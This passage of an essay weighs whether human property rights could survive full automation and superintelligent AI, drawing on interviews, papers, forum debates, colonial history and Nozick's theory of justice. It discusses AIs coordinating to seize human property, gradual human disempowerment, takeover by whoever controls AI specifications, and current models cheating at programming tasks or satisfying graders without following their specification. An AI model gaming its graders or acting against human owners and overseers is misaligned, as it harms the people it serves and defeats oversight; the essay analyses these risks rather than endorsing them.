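Reliable commitments wouldn't necessarily bring peace among the AIs. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, gives the example of an AI that demands everything if it can prove the other side will give in, and otherwise fights for at least half. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make commitments can enable extortion as well as cooperation. AIs facing these risks would have more reason to value ordinary property rules, which helps Assadi's case.

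A theorem in Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* is less encouraging for human owners. If every player strictly prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing course alone, then any of four cooperation mechanisms can sustain that outcome, even among selfish players. The theorem doesn't show that language models would find it in practice. It also concerns only the players, and people who could neither help nor hurt the AIs might not count as players. Dividing up human property could then be an outcome that every player prefers.

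People could use similar technology to protect themselves. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes sending a superintelligent guardian with every probe that leaves the solar system. The guardian would be more powerful than anyone in the new colony and would enforce a short list of rules, including respect for property. Its protection would not depend on AIs fearing one another. But bad rules could become permanent, and if all the guardians had the same flaw, every colony would be in danger at once. *If Anyone Builds It* also casts doubt on whether humans could tell a fair design from one that cheats them, so people would have to settle the design while they could still understand it.

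Assadi answers the general worry about superior coordinators by comparing them to Amazon. Amazon has legal structures and software that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, yet it doesn't take his ice cream. This shows that a large gap in sophistication needn't lead to theft. However, Amazon leaves him alone because police and courts stronger than any company protect everyone, not because it fears that Walmart would take its warehouses next. In a world run by AIs, the police would presumably be AIs too.

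### A rule that excludes only humans

Filan's main objection was that humans who produce nothing are easy to exclude from property protections. Property rights encourage people to work and invest, but that is no reason to protect owners who do neither. AIs could take those owners' property and still protect the property of everyone who is productive.

Assadi answered that useful AIs may not stay useful. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, A, B and C, in order of ability. If the AIs take human property because humans are useless, the A's have to expect to lose their own property when they become obsolete, and any AI that hopes to retire has to expect the same.

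Filan then imagined AIs that could never become obsolete and did 60 percent of the work, while lesser AIs did the other 40 percent. Assadi thought the lesser AIs might strike or demand higher pay if they saw humans lose everything. If they permanently did a tenth less work, total output would fall by roughly 4 percent, which would outweigh the gain from seizing a human share of 1 percent. Filan replied that the top AIs could kill the lesser ones as well and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi said the victims might destroy the computers first. An economy might also always need small, cheap models for simple work, in which case the victors would have to build more of them.

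The argument from obsolescence depends on why the AIs take human property. An AI that might become useless has something to fear if they take it from humans for being useless, but much less to fear if they take it from humans for being human, because an AI can't become human. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn, since nobody who sees him concludes that he is a thief. *On Owning Galaxies* similarly objects that AIs might well recognise one another's property without including humans in the agreement.

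Many societies have had rules that made property secure for some groups and not for others. In England, a married woman's earnings and belongings generally went to her husband until Parliament changed the law in 1870 and 1882. England industrialised while this rule was in force, and its property was very secure by the standards of the day. Husbands didn't worry that the rule would be extended to them, because it applied only to wives and they could never be part of that group.

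Assadi's example on the other side is Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident when the regime began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Persecution can spread, and AIs couldn't be certain that a rule against human property would never extend to their own. But the English rule lasted for centuries without spreading to men, so the fear of being next seems to depend a great deal on how clear the boundary is and whether anyone can end up on the wrong side of it.

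Assadi also questions whether AIs would unite against humans. He argues that most natural divisions between groups don't lead to war, and that future conflicts might be between coalitions that each include both humans and AIs. He thinks denying AIs any rights would do more than anything else to unite them against people, as slavery has united slaves against free people. His argument is plausible while humans and AIs still own businesses together and need one another, but it is weaker once humans contribute nothing to their coalition.

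### Ants and pigs

Filan also compared humans' position to that of animals, whose land and lives people take without fearing for their own. Assadi replied that we don't trade with ants because we can't explain to them what a trade is. If we could, we might hire them to clean the insides of pipes, an example he credits to Katja Grace. AIs can talk to us, so he thinks we would keep whatever forms of property we can understand.

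Filan wondered whether AIs might make another leap as large as language, and leave humans as far behind them as ants are behind humans. Assadi thought AIs that had made one leap would still worry about missing the next. He also suggested humans might be upgraded to keep up, although Filan expected upgrades to be easier for AIs.

Filan then gave the example of pigs, which seem to understand not wanting to be killed. Assadi replied that animals don't respect this rule themselves. Filan pointed out that Assadi's argument doesn't require the victims to respect the rule. It only requires the strong to worry about someone stronger, and this worry hasn't stopped people from eating pigs.

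Assadi's better answer was that most people have never thought about how future AIs might judge them, whereas AIs will know that more capable successors are coming. He said he might become vegetarian again for this reason. Filan had the impression that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, though they have thought about powerful successors more than most others have. This informal evidence suggests that the fear of setting a bad example is fairly weak.

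### Tasmania, India and the Cherokee

Assadi argues that conquerors have rarely taken everything, even from much weaker peoples, and that the worst cases mostly involved groups with no shared legal system. His main exception is Tasmania, where he thinks total seizure may have made sense for the British. Tasmanians had been cut off from the Australian mainland for about 12,000 years and had lost much of their technology. He says they had no authorities to negotiate with.

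Historical accounts contradict him on this point. The National Museum of Australia's *The Black Line* describes nine nations with known leaders. Clements, in *The Tasmanian resistance fighter we should remember as a war hero*, recounts that colonial envoys offered terms to one of these leaders, Tongerlongeter, on New Year's Eve 1831. If his people laid down their arms, they could stay on their land under the protection of a government representative once order returned. Only 26 were left. They went to Hobart, where the governor received them, and ten days later they sailed into exile on Flinders Island. Most of the Tasmanians exiled there died within a few years, though Tasmania has a thriving Aboriginal community today.

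The British could therefore make a deal, and they broke it when the other side became too weak to enforce it. This is a worse precedent for human owners than the one Assadi describes.

The war does support his view that seizure can be expensive. In 1830 more than 2,200 men formed a human chain, swept across the settled districts and captured two people. The operation cost about half the colony's revenue that year. Governor George Arthur later called it "a great oversight" not to have made a treaty. But these costs came from armed resistance, which superhuman AIs might easily overcome. Neither account describes settlers losing confidence in their own titles because the government had taken Aboriginal land.

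Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, as Assadi notes, so India at first seems to fit his argument better. The maharajahs' territory covered two fifths of the subcontinent and held a quarter of its people (The India Forum, 2021), and Hyderabad survived until 1948 (*Princely States*). But the British ruled Bengal and Awadh directly by 1856, and *The Long-term Impact of Colonial Rule* (Iyer, 2002) found that they annexed land very selectively, concentrating on areas with high agricultural potential.

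The princes who survived were also useful, because they governed large areas on Britain's behalf. Assadi told Filan that the Spanish similarly turned the Aztec royal family into nobles to make Mexico easier to run. Idle humans could not offer AIs this kind of help. The Indian case is also only indirect evidence about private property, since the princes mainly kept or lost the right to rule and tax.

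The Cherokee had gone furthest towards joining their conquerors' system. In Assadi's account, President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native American tribes to take up modern farming, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could give up the rest in a partly forced sale. The Cherokee did so and adopted a government similar to the American one, but Andrew Jackson's administration abandoned the bargain. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but soldiers still drove the Cherokee out in 1838.

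Assadi considers the removal irrational because it gave other tribes good reason to fight the United States and distrust its offers. He may be right, but the people who lost trust were other potential victims. White Americans went on buying and selling land, including land that had belonged to the Cherokee, and had little reason to think they would be next. In the model's terms, q was close to zero for the voters who supported the policy. Assadi also argues that irrational seizures tell us little about AIs, which would act on their interests, but an AI that miscalculated its interests could still seize people's property.

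### How seizures could spread

Drawing on the Cherokee case, Filan suggested that one AI's seizure of human property could lead others to do the same. Each AI might have only a small chance, say 0.5 percent, of seizing some property, but after one had done it, the others would have less reason to hold back. If the chances are independent, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one of 100 such AIs will start, and a 92 percent chance with 500. Having many AIs makes a single ruler less likely, but it also means that more of them could be the first to seize property.

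Assadi found this somewhat concerning. He suggested that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land. The AIs would have to think that protecting humans was worth the effort, which again depends on how much they feared losing their own property next.

AIs could also take part of what humans own, by force or through legislation. A small seizure would gain them less but would probably also alarm fewer owners, so the fear that prevents total expropriation might not prevent a series of small seizures. Filan asked whether the historical record suggested a war in which people would lose a tenth of their property. Assadi thought such a war would be much more likely if AIs had no property of their own, but he expected some wars, revolutions and expropriation either way.

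In the AXRP interview, he put the risk of outcomes such as human extinction or slavery at 5 to 10 percent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from one AI, or a tightly coordinated group, quickly outgrowing the rest of the economy. These are rough guesses about only the very worst outcomes, and he acknowledges that people could survive and still lose some of what they own.

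## Would law and government go on protecting human owners?

Property rights depend on whoever enforces them. Jan Kulveit, who studies AI at Charles University in Prague, points out in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a government or company. The row is worth something because the state has a monopoly on violence, can find out when someone violates the right, and is willing to intervene on the owner's behalf. Economic models usually assume all of this. Kulveit argues that assuming stable property therefore also means assuming a good deal about who governs.

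On AXRP, Assadi expected AIs to spare idle human owners because robbing them might upset capital markets. But in versions (b) and (c) of the scenario, a human government is in charge, at least to begin with, so owners would first depend on it. *Against the Permanent Underclass* raises this problem for version (c). It predicts that returns on capital will jump and a large, unhappy underclass will emerge for a time, but argues that capital owners are unlikely to stay dominant permanently, since someone has to protect their property, hold the monopoly on violence and keep the computing clusters running.

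### Why governments have needed people

People in a democracy can vote out a government that neglects them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments have also had reason to serve people because a state can't run without their taxes, work and willingness to fight, and that this may matter even more than the vote. This dependence is easy to overlook because every state so far has had it.

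The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their citizens when they depended on them. A government that wants a productive economy has to educate its workers, and one that wants a motivated army drawn from the whole population has reason to extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments invested in education, and both countries became democracies about two generations later. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. If he treats their families badly enough, they can overthrow him or stand aside while someone else does.

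AI could end all these kinds of dependence. If machines produced most of the output, most tax revenue would come from the profits they generated, and a government would lose less by neglecting its schools. Automated weapons and surveillance would leave fewer people in a position to refuse orders, and might let the police stop a protest before it began. Governments would have ordinary reasons to make these changes, since machines can work around the clock and don't take bribes, and rival countries would be using them. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that, across society, AI that replaces labour weakens the incentive to care about people while making existing powers more effective and more entrenched.

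The best real evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite research finding that citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that the government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Moravec used some of the same countries, the Gulf oil states, to show that people can enjoy a life without work. Both uses seem fair, since Gulf citizens have little say in government but have kept their incomes for decades. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is, so older institutions can survive a large unearned income. However, all these governments still need human soldiers and police, and no state has yet been able to do without people entirely, so the full argument is an extrapolation.

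It also leaves out the falling cost of looking after people. If output grew a thousandfold, giving everyone today's average income would take only 0.1 percent of it. Zvi thinks a very small tax could keep everyone alive in great comfort, though he calls this charity, because the recipients would have no leverage. A government might need only a weak reason to pay so little. But providing people with land and energy would cost much more, because machines also need them and can't simply produce more.

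### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms while their influence over the economy shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. The paper also describes both degrees for culture and the state.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
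|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well, but AIs control more and more of the resources and make most decisions | People can't afford enough land, energy or other necessities |
| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins of a culture made mostly by AI | People can't follow the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but votes change very little | The government serves itself, under laws no human can understand |

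The Indigenous peoples of North America are the cultural example of the milder kind. Many of their artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

Libertarian utopia is by definition a case of relative disempowerment, since the people in Tegmark's human-only zones live well but have no influence over the machine zones. The paper's argument therefore counts against the scenario only if relative disempowerment tends to turn into the worse kind.

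According to the paper, this is likely because losses in one area cause losses in the others. Suppose a company replaces its staff with AI and becomes more profitable. It can spend part of the profit on lobbying against rules that would slow it down, and part on advertising that makes people comfortable with the change. The tobacco industry did both for decades. Looser rules then let other companies replace their staff too. Workers lose income, the government collects less tax from them, and it has less reason to listen when they complain. By then they may get much of their news, and even their friendship, from AI systems that affect what they complain about. Nobody has to plan any of this, and every AI involved could be doing what its user asked.

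Remedies can make the problem worse. If the government replaces lost wages with a payment to everyone, it supports citizens who no longer fund it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, since people escape dependence on the market by depending more on the state.

A shareholder depends on the state for her dividends as much as someone on a public payment does. Even though she partly owns the company, it pays her because a court would make it pay. However, a government probably finds it easier to cut a public payment than to cancel shares.

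The paper also suggests limiting what AIs can own, taxing the revenue they generate, and building AI delegates to represent people's interests. It treats limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. The more wealth a limit prevents companies from creating, the more they gain by getting round it, and a country that kept strict limits could fall behind one that didn't.

### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios like this one contain only feedback that makes matters worse. The people in them see their influence shrink and do almost nothing about it. He thinks the scenarios treat technology as the force that drives history and leave out how people interpret a new technology, organise around it and fight over it.

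His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who wrecked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may organise better than the Luddites did. Jedlička expects people who depend on the AI industry to form one political bloc and people it has harmed to form another.

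He also doubts that every country would go the same way. The European Union has long protected workers, the Chinese Communist Party controls companies tightly, and the United States has mostly left AI firms alone. These differences count against the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the loss would be global and permanent.

The "social singularity" of the title is a sudden break in society caused by people expecting superintelligence, possibly long before it exists. Fear of the technology could lead to laws or unrest that prevent it from arriving, which would make the forecast self-defeating.

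Kulveit and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They consider whether people would notice and coordinate to stop what was happening, but argue that every tool they might use, such as the state or public opinion, would be under pressure at the same time. They also expect automated policing to make revolt much harder. Jedlička criticises them for dealing with conflict so briefly, but concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at. He doesn't estimate how likely any path is.

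He is right that people would resist, but they might resist too late. A strike works only while an employer needs the strikers, and a mutiny only while the army needs soldiers. The Luddites lost even though they had more leverage than people would have after full automation.

Successful resistance might not help owners either, because it could keep humans in charge of the economy and still leave shareholders with nothing. The angriest people would probably be those who had lost their jobs and owned nothing, and their obvious target would be whoever owned the machines. Jedlička mentions Karl Marx's theory as one that helped to mobilise people. Where the movements it inspired took power, they usually abolished private ownership of industry.

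### Seizure when the machines keep working

Borretti (2026) argues in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that even billionaires would lose their property, and that well-behaved AI would make this easier. Borretti describes society after full automation as a pyramid. AIs and robots form the base and do all the work. The state is at the top because it enforces property rights and can redefine them. Between them is a very thin layer of human owners, whom neither needs, since the machines can work without them and the state can give the machines orders directly.

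The arrangement might last until a serious war. The government would then want factories and aircraft, and the owners would go to court to stop it from taking them. Because the owners would have no army and do no useful work, the government could arrest them and take their shares. A missile company, for example, could get a new board of generals and members of Congress, and the obedient AI running the company would follow their instructions and continue building missiles.

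Countries with secure property do better today than countries that rob their citizens because, Borretti argues, people stop working and investing when they expect the state to take the proceeds. He thinks this usual case for protecting property wouldn't hold with obedient AIs, which would keep working, as bees do after the beekeeper has taken the honey.

This is a good answer, but it depends on AIs owning property. Assadi wants them to have their own so that a seizure would frighten those doing the work. If AIs own nothing and obey whoever holds the title, a seizure won't frighten any of the workers. Building perfectly obedient machines would therefore remove a government's main economic reason to respect anyone's shares.

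The weaker part of the argument is the claim that the rich have little political power of their own. Borretti calls this claim the crux and admits he probably can't prove it in one essay. Rich people can influence governments without an army. Zvi quotes the investor Paul Graham, who once thought technology billionaires mostly left politics alone but now sees some of them swaying elections, paying for pardons and buying news media.

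Owners have also beaten a government in court during a war. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the main American steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners, who had no army either, sued. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman in June, and he returned the mills. But the war didn't threaten the existence of the United States, and the Court objected mainly because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure. A more frightened Congress could have authorised it.

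In the last stage of Borretti's argument, the politicians and generals lose power too. People are the slowest part of any military decision, since they need sleep and have a fraction of the machines' information. A country gains an advantage over its rivals by leaving people out of more decisions, so in the end the humans choose from a list of options that an AI has written. Borretti concedes that people might keep some productive role beside AIs, in which case much of this wouldn't follow.

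A fast-moving war could plausibly push governments to take people out of decisions. It is less clear that the same pressure applies to property courts or land registries, where a country loses little by taking an extra week. Governments could automate their air defences and still let human judges decide who owns what, although the judges would then depend on the machines to enforce their rulings.

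### Losing a home to a land tax

Owners could also lose property through a law that applies to everyone equally. A commenter on the forum LessWrong asked what would happen if AIs adopted the ideas of Henry George, the nineteenth-century American writer who wanted to tax the full rental value of land. Many economists like this tax because it can't reduce the amount of land. The commenter's flat had room for several hundred server racks, so the tax would reflect what a data centre would pay for the space, and an owner who couldn't pay that much could lose the flat.

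Suppose a family's plot could earn $60,000 a year as part of a data centre. Without a land tax, and at an interest rate of 5 percent, it would sell for $1.2 million. A buyer pays for the rent left after tax, so

price of land = (yearly rent − yearly land tax) / interest rate

If the tax takes 80 percent of the rent, the family owes $48,000 a year and the price falls to $240,000. If it takes all of it, the family owes $60,000 a year to stay in its own home, and the land sells for nothing. Tegmark's mixed zones would stop working, because people there live on the high price that AIs pay for small pieces of land.

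A second commenter replied that people could pay the tax out of their other investments. Index funds and gold should rise as the economy grows, and their owners don't have to produce anything to benefit. This works only if the family's income keeps up with the rent. Suppose the family has $180,000 a year left after living costs, three times the full tax. If this surplus grows by 5 percent a year and the tax by 10 percent, the tax overtakes it after about 24 years. Dilution makes this more likely because it means AIs' ability to pay for land grows faster than people's.

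The first commenter didn't expect such a political system to leave people alone. With 8 trillion AIs and 8 billion humans, people would have 0.1 percent of the votes, and AIs could set taxes on land, or even on atoms, that no human could pay. The same commenter compared idle humans to pensioners, whom younger people could in theory rob but don't, because they hope to retire themselves, care about their parents, and would find it hard to organise. Of these reasons, only the difficulty of organising would apply to AIs, and very intelligent AIs might organise easily.

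The second commenter answered, much as Assadi does, that AIs that used taxes to take one group's property would have to worry about others doing the same to them. On this view, secure property is stable when nobody knows who will be powerful later, and when parties either dislike risk or gain from investment and trade. Modern societies, for example, tolerate even the Amish. The two commenters ended up disagreeing about facts that nobody knows yet, such as how averse to risk AIs will be and how much they will specialise.

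The land tax is a more serious threat than this exchange suggests. Assadi's argument relies on AIs fearing that a rule against humans would later be extended to them, but a land tax doesn't mention humans. It falls on whoever makes less from a piece of land than the best alternative user could, and an efficient data centre can always pay it. AIs could therefore support the tax without setting a precedent they had reason to fear.

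The rules of a tax on spending would also treat humans and AIs alike. Some economists prefer it to a tax on wealth because it doesn't discourage investment. But Zvi points out that AIs don't consume in the ordinary sense, so humans would pay nearly all of it. In the earlier example of people living off their capital, humans spent 3 percent of their wealth a year and AIs caught up with them after 153 years. If a tax raised the cost of living the same way to 4.5 percent of wealth, AIs would catch up after 102 years.

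The same land tax could rescue people if they received the revenue, which would depend on who controlled the treasury. AIs would pay enormous sums for land, and an equal share of the proceeds might support even people who owned nothing. Zvi favours taxing natural resources on Earth for the revenue, regardless of the tax's effect on inequality.

### Does a title deed mean anything to a superintelligence?

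Critics raised many of these worries in response to Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality under full automation. Several thought it pointless to ask which humans would own the galaxies. In a response that Zvi quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that property had certainly not survived changes of this size in the past. Kulveit mocked the belief that AI shares will always be valuable as a second stage of denial, which people reach after they stop believing the same about their labour. The technology analyst Ben Thompson found it odd to imagine AI with such fantastic abilities still under human control and subject to the property law of 2025.

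Zvi listed the assumptions the essay depends on, some of them unstated. Humans would have to survive, remain the main owners of capital, and make sensible investment decisions while machines far smarter than they are tried to influence them. Their property claims would have to hold without limit, on the scale of galaxies. The proposed taxes would need a government strong enough to collect them.

Patel answered that the essay only describes what follows if ownership still counts. This is a fair defence of the reasoning, and people do need to think about good outcomes before they happen. Kulveit accepts such arguments if their authors mark the assumptions clearly. He objects when readers, and sometimes authors, treat the result as a forecast or a basis for policy. He imagines an argument that depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right. If they are independent,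 the chance that all ten hold is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent.

Those numbers are only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions being independent. If the ten assumptions were all true or all false together, the chance would still be 60 percent. Some of the assumptions in this dispute do go together, since people are more likely to keep their property if they keep control of AI. But Kulveit suspects that others conflict. Thompson's objection is an example, because the more capable the machines are, the harder it is to believe that humans still control them.

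Yudkowsky's comparison proves too much. Every title deed is a piece of paper, and no homeowner today could defend her house against the army. She keeps it because people with power have reasons to enforce her claim. The sea has no reasons, so the comparison assumes that nobody powerful would have a reason to enforce human titles, which is what the critics need to show.

Kulveit's essay has a better argument, which compares people among superintelligent AIs to five-year-olds among adults. Parents can change what a young child wants by explaining consequences or offering new experiences, often without force. Children also know so little that adults could easily cheat them, so the law gives them special protection. If adults came to need similar protection from AIs, society could no longer start from the libertarian assumption that people should be free to make whatever bargains they like. A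 reader replied that modern countries already restrict some addictive products and are still mostly liberal. That is true, but the restrictions would have to cover much more than addiction, since an AI might persuade someone to sell almost anything. Tegmark's human-only zones already depend on such a restriction, the ban on selling land to non-humans.

### Could AIs carry today's laws forward?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has given the most detailed defence of the idea that property might survive. He doesn't think the scenario is likely, and in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* he calls rule by a few rich people a "tiny shoreline of possibilities" between annihilation and plenty for everyone. But when *On Owning Galaxies* attacked the idea as a failure of imagination, he replied in a comment that the idea deserved to be taken seriously.

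Alexander's argument starts from how companies train AI now. OpenAI, for example, publishes a long specification of how its models should behave. Alexander expects future specifications to contain roughly what an employer would tell a good remote worker: serve your users well, don't break the law, and defer to a corporate board in certain cases. He thinks the government would join that board once it understood what was at stake. If progress from remote worker to superintelligence is quick, nobody will have much time to replace these instructions. Superintelligent AIs would then obey the law and give policymakers good advice, and the new order would develop from the existing one. The people in charge would mostly be rich and would not want to abolish money.

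The argument works only if AIs follow their specifications. Alexander's critics pointed out that current models don't do this reliably and sometimes cheat at programming tasks. He answered that he was describing the kind of alignment companies are attempting, and that if people survive at all, it may be because this attempt eventually succeeded. So his claim also depends on that attempt succeeding. Another commenter thought the cheating was fairly narrow, because training on programming tasks had rewarded it. Others replied that a model can learn to satisfy the people or programs grading it without adopting the document they use to grade it.

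A specification written for chatbots may also contain little that is relevant to a superintelligence. It deals mainly with misuse and honesty towards users. One critic noted that under OpenAI's version, models should not pursue computing power or avoid shutdown for their own sake, yet the company also wants AI systems to carry out long research projects with little supervision. The critic also pointed out that models are not supposed to act as enforcers of the law. This is sensible for a chatbot, but an AI could follow such a specification perfectly and do nothing while someone else took a person's house.

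Much of the exchange was about whether the head of an AI company could secretly rewrite the specification to take power. Alexander thinks this would be very hard, and compares it to a hospital director trying to get staff to poison the patients he dislikes. The leader would have to replace the alignment team with people who were both loyal and extremely competent, since a mistake could destroy the world. The new team would then need months to retrain every important model without a colleague asking questions or warning the government. Safety researchers at OpenAI have previously criticised its leadership, resigned and started rival companies, which suggests that not everyone there would quietly go along.

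Critics replied that Stalin gained power by putting loyal people in important posts one at a time. A plot might also consist of steps that look harmless separately. For example, a company could train its AI to follow the latest specification carrying the company's digital signature. Whoever held the signing key could then publish a new version at the right moment, without retraining the AI. Alexander's argument is strongest against a plot that needs many people, so its force depends on whether companies design their systems that way. Requiring several institutions to approve any change would help.

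A whole company might also act against everyone else with the support of most of its staff. Publishing the specification offers some protection, but outsiders would need a way to check that the models had learned the published version.

Even if nobody rewrites the specification, Alexander's law-abiding AIs would protect owners only as long as the law did. The AI in Borretti's missile company likewise followed its instructions both before and after the government seized the shares. An instruction not to break the law stops an AI from stealing, but a legislature could still pass a wealth tax, a land tax or an act of expropriation, and the instruction may oblige the AI to carry it out.

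Alexander accepts that owners would no longer be the most powerful people. He points to one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped to write, in which a committee of technology executives and government officials controls the superintelligent AIs. Money still exists, people with AI shares become extremely rich, and everyone has enough, but no fortune makes its owner as powerful as the committee. A reader thought this supported the critics, because the committee had replaced the shareholders as the ruling class, much as industrialists had replaced the aristocracy.

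Another participant, who defended the idea of owning galaxies, still thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that AI wouldn't respect property. In the remaining cases, he thought a company's board might divide the universe according to shareholdings, since shares are an obvious focal point. A sceptic replied that people who had just seized control of the world would have little reason to reward shareholders who took no part, and would more naturally split the universe equally among themselves.

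## Is the outcome just, and would people live well in it?

Even if people kept their property, the outcome might not be a libertarian utopia. A libertarian society has to respect everyone's rights, and a utopia has to be a good place to live.

### Nozick's test

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known libertarian account of just ownership in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). He held that whether property is justly owned depends on how people came to own it, however unequal the result. In his view, people are entitled to a thing if they justly took it when nobody owned it, if they received it in a just transfer from someone entitled to it, or if it makes up for an earlier theft.

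Nozick's most famous example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains in detail, concerns the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. The example starts with any division of income that seems fair. A million fans then pay 25 cents each to watch Chamberlain play, which makes him $250,000 richer. The fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, so Nozick asks how the new division could be unjust.

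The same reasoning applies to version (c), in which a few people own nearly all the machines. If the founders of AI companies acquired their shares fairly and left them to their children, the children are entitled to those shares even if they never do anything useful.

Nozick had a second argument against redistribution, which full automation weakens. He compared taxing a worker's earnings to making her work unpaid hours for other people. A tax on a fully automated factory doesn't take any of its owner's working hours, except perhaps those she worked to buy it.

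Version (b) is harder to judge. Nozick thought that the core of owning a thing is the right to decide what happens to it, and nominal owners can't decide that in practice. But on his view, whether the outcome is just depends on how they lost control. Shareholders who freely appointed AI managers, and later couldn't follow what the managers were doing, made a bad bargain, but nobody robbed them. They would have a real complaint if the managers had got the job by hiding their goals.

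The test also requires a history free of force and fraud, which few large fortunes have. Nozick accepted that most property fails this requirement, and he suggested that governments might have to tax groups that probably gained from past injustice and pay groups that probably lost. Full automation would make such transfers more urgent, because the descendants of people who lost their land could no longer recover the loss by working.

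### Water holes and galaxies

Taking something that nobody owns leaves less for everyone else. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought this was acceptable if the taker left "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick's version of this condition, the Lockean proviso, is easier to satisfy. It allows the taking if other people are no worse off overall than if the thing had stayed free for all to use, or if the taker compensates them for being worse off.

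Someone who takes the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes for a drink. The same goes for someone whose water hole is the only one left after the others dry up, even though he did nothing wrong. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it, because anyone else can still get the chemicals.

Much of what AIs build would resemble the drug, but the land and energy they need are more like the water. In Korinek's model, machines can multiply until people who own no land can't live on their wages. Those people would be worse off than if the land had stayed open to everyone, because they could at least have farmed or hunted on it. Nozick's theory would entitle them to compensation, which is a libertarian argument for a basic income.

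But that income could be tiny. Suppose someone could scrape a living worth $1,500 a year from common land, and the AI economy leaves her with nothing. The owners then owe her $1,500 a year, however rich they are. If cheap machine-made goods already let her live that well, the owners owe her nothing.

The proviso also applies to purchases, which matters in Tegmark's mixed zones, where AIs buy land from willing sellers. Nozick wrote that nobody may buy all the drinkable water in the world, even if every seller agrees. He thought this would almost never happen, because the remaining water would get more expensive as the buyer acquired more. But he imagined an exception in which a buyer makes secret offers to all the owners at once, and each sells believing she can easily buy more from the others. AIs could do that, or pay the rising price. A long series of fair sales could then have an unjust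 result under Nozick's own theory.

Some philosophers think the proviso is much more demanding. The chapter *entitlement theory without entitlements* argues that no existing property rights satisfy it. If so, no version of the scenario is just, because nobody rightfully owned the land or the machines to begin with.

Nozick never spelled out how people come to own things that nobody owned before, and this is a serious gap when his theory is applied to space. He joked about whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the ocean then owns it. Landing a probe on one asteroid gives the probe's owner a similarly weak claim to the rest of the galaxy.

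Even if landing were enough, the claim might not last forever. Nozick discusses someone who finds a useful substance in a remote place and takes all of it. At first this leaves nobody worse off, because no one else would have found it. But as time passes, it becomes more likely that someone else would have, so Nozick suggests limiting the finder's rights, perhaps by restricting what he can leave to his heirs. He supports time limits on patents for similar reasons. By this reasoning, whoever reached a galaxy first would have something like a lease, which would run out around the time others would have arrived, and that might be soon if several groups were racing there.

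Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, are less worried about a "seizers keepers" rule, under which the first to grab resources in space keeps them. They argue that trade moves resources to whoever can use them best, and that early winners often lose their lead, as Standard Oil and U.S. Steel lost their dominance of world markets. An owner who hoards a resource also gives other people a reason to invent substitutes.

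This is a better argument about efficiency than about fairness, because someone who sells a galaxy receives its price and is just as rich after the sale. Standard Oil also lost its dominance partly because a government broke it up, which would be much harder to do to an owner many light years away. And matter and energy have no obvious substitute.

### Selling to a better persuader

Tegmark worried that superintelligent machines could talk people into giving up their land. Nozick never defined exactly what makes a transfer just, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, by common intuition, the exchange must be informed and voluntary. This rules out a buyer who lies about the contract. It is less clear whether it rules out a buyer who says only true things but knows which of them will persuade this seller, or one who spends years as her friend and changes what she wants.

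Nozick opposed paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. He wanted rights to protect even choices that leave the chooser worse off. On his view, a foolish sale can still be just, so anyone who calls it unjust has to argue that the seller didn't really choose it.

One possible test is whether she would still approve of the sale if she understood how the buyer had persuaded her. If she learned that an AI had picked its arguments by simulating thousands of conversations with her, she might feel cheated even though every statement was true. But much ordinary advertising might fail this test too, and she might need another AI to explain the method.

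The ban on selling to non-humans in Tegmark's human-only zones avoids some of these difficulties. In the last part of his book, Nozick described a framework in which people form whatever communities they like and may give up some of their rights to join one. A community that forbids selling land to machines fits this framework if its members can leave. But their children never agreed to the ban, and Nozick wrote that tacit consent "isn't worth the paper it's not written on." The founders could address this by writing the ban into the title to the land, so that their children would inherit land that already carried the restriction.

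### Can anyone own an AI?

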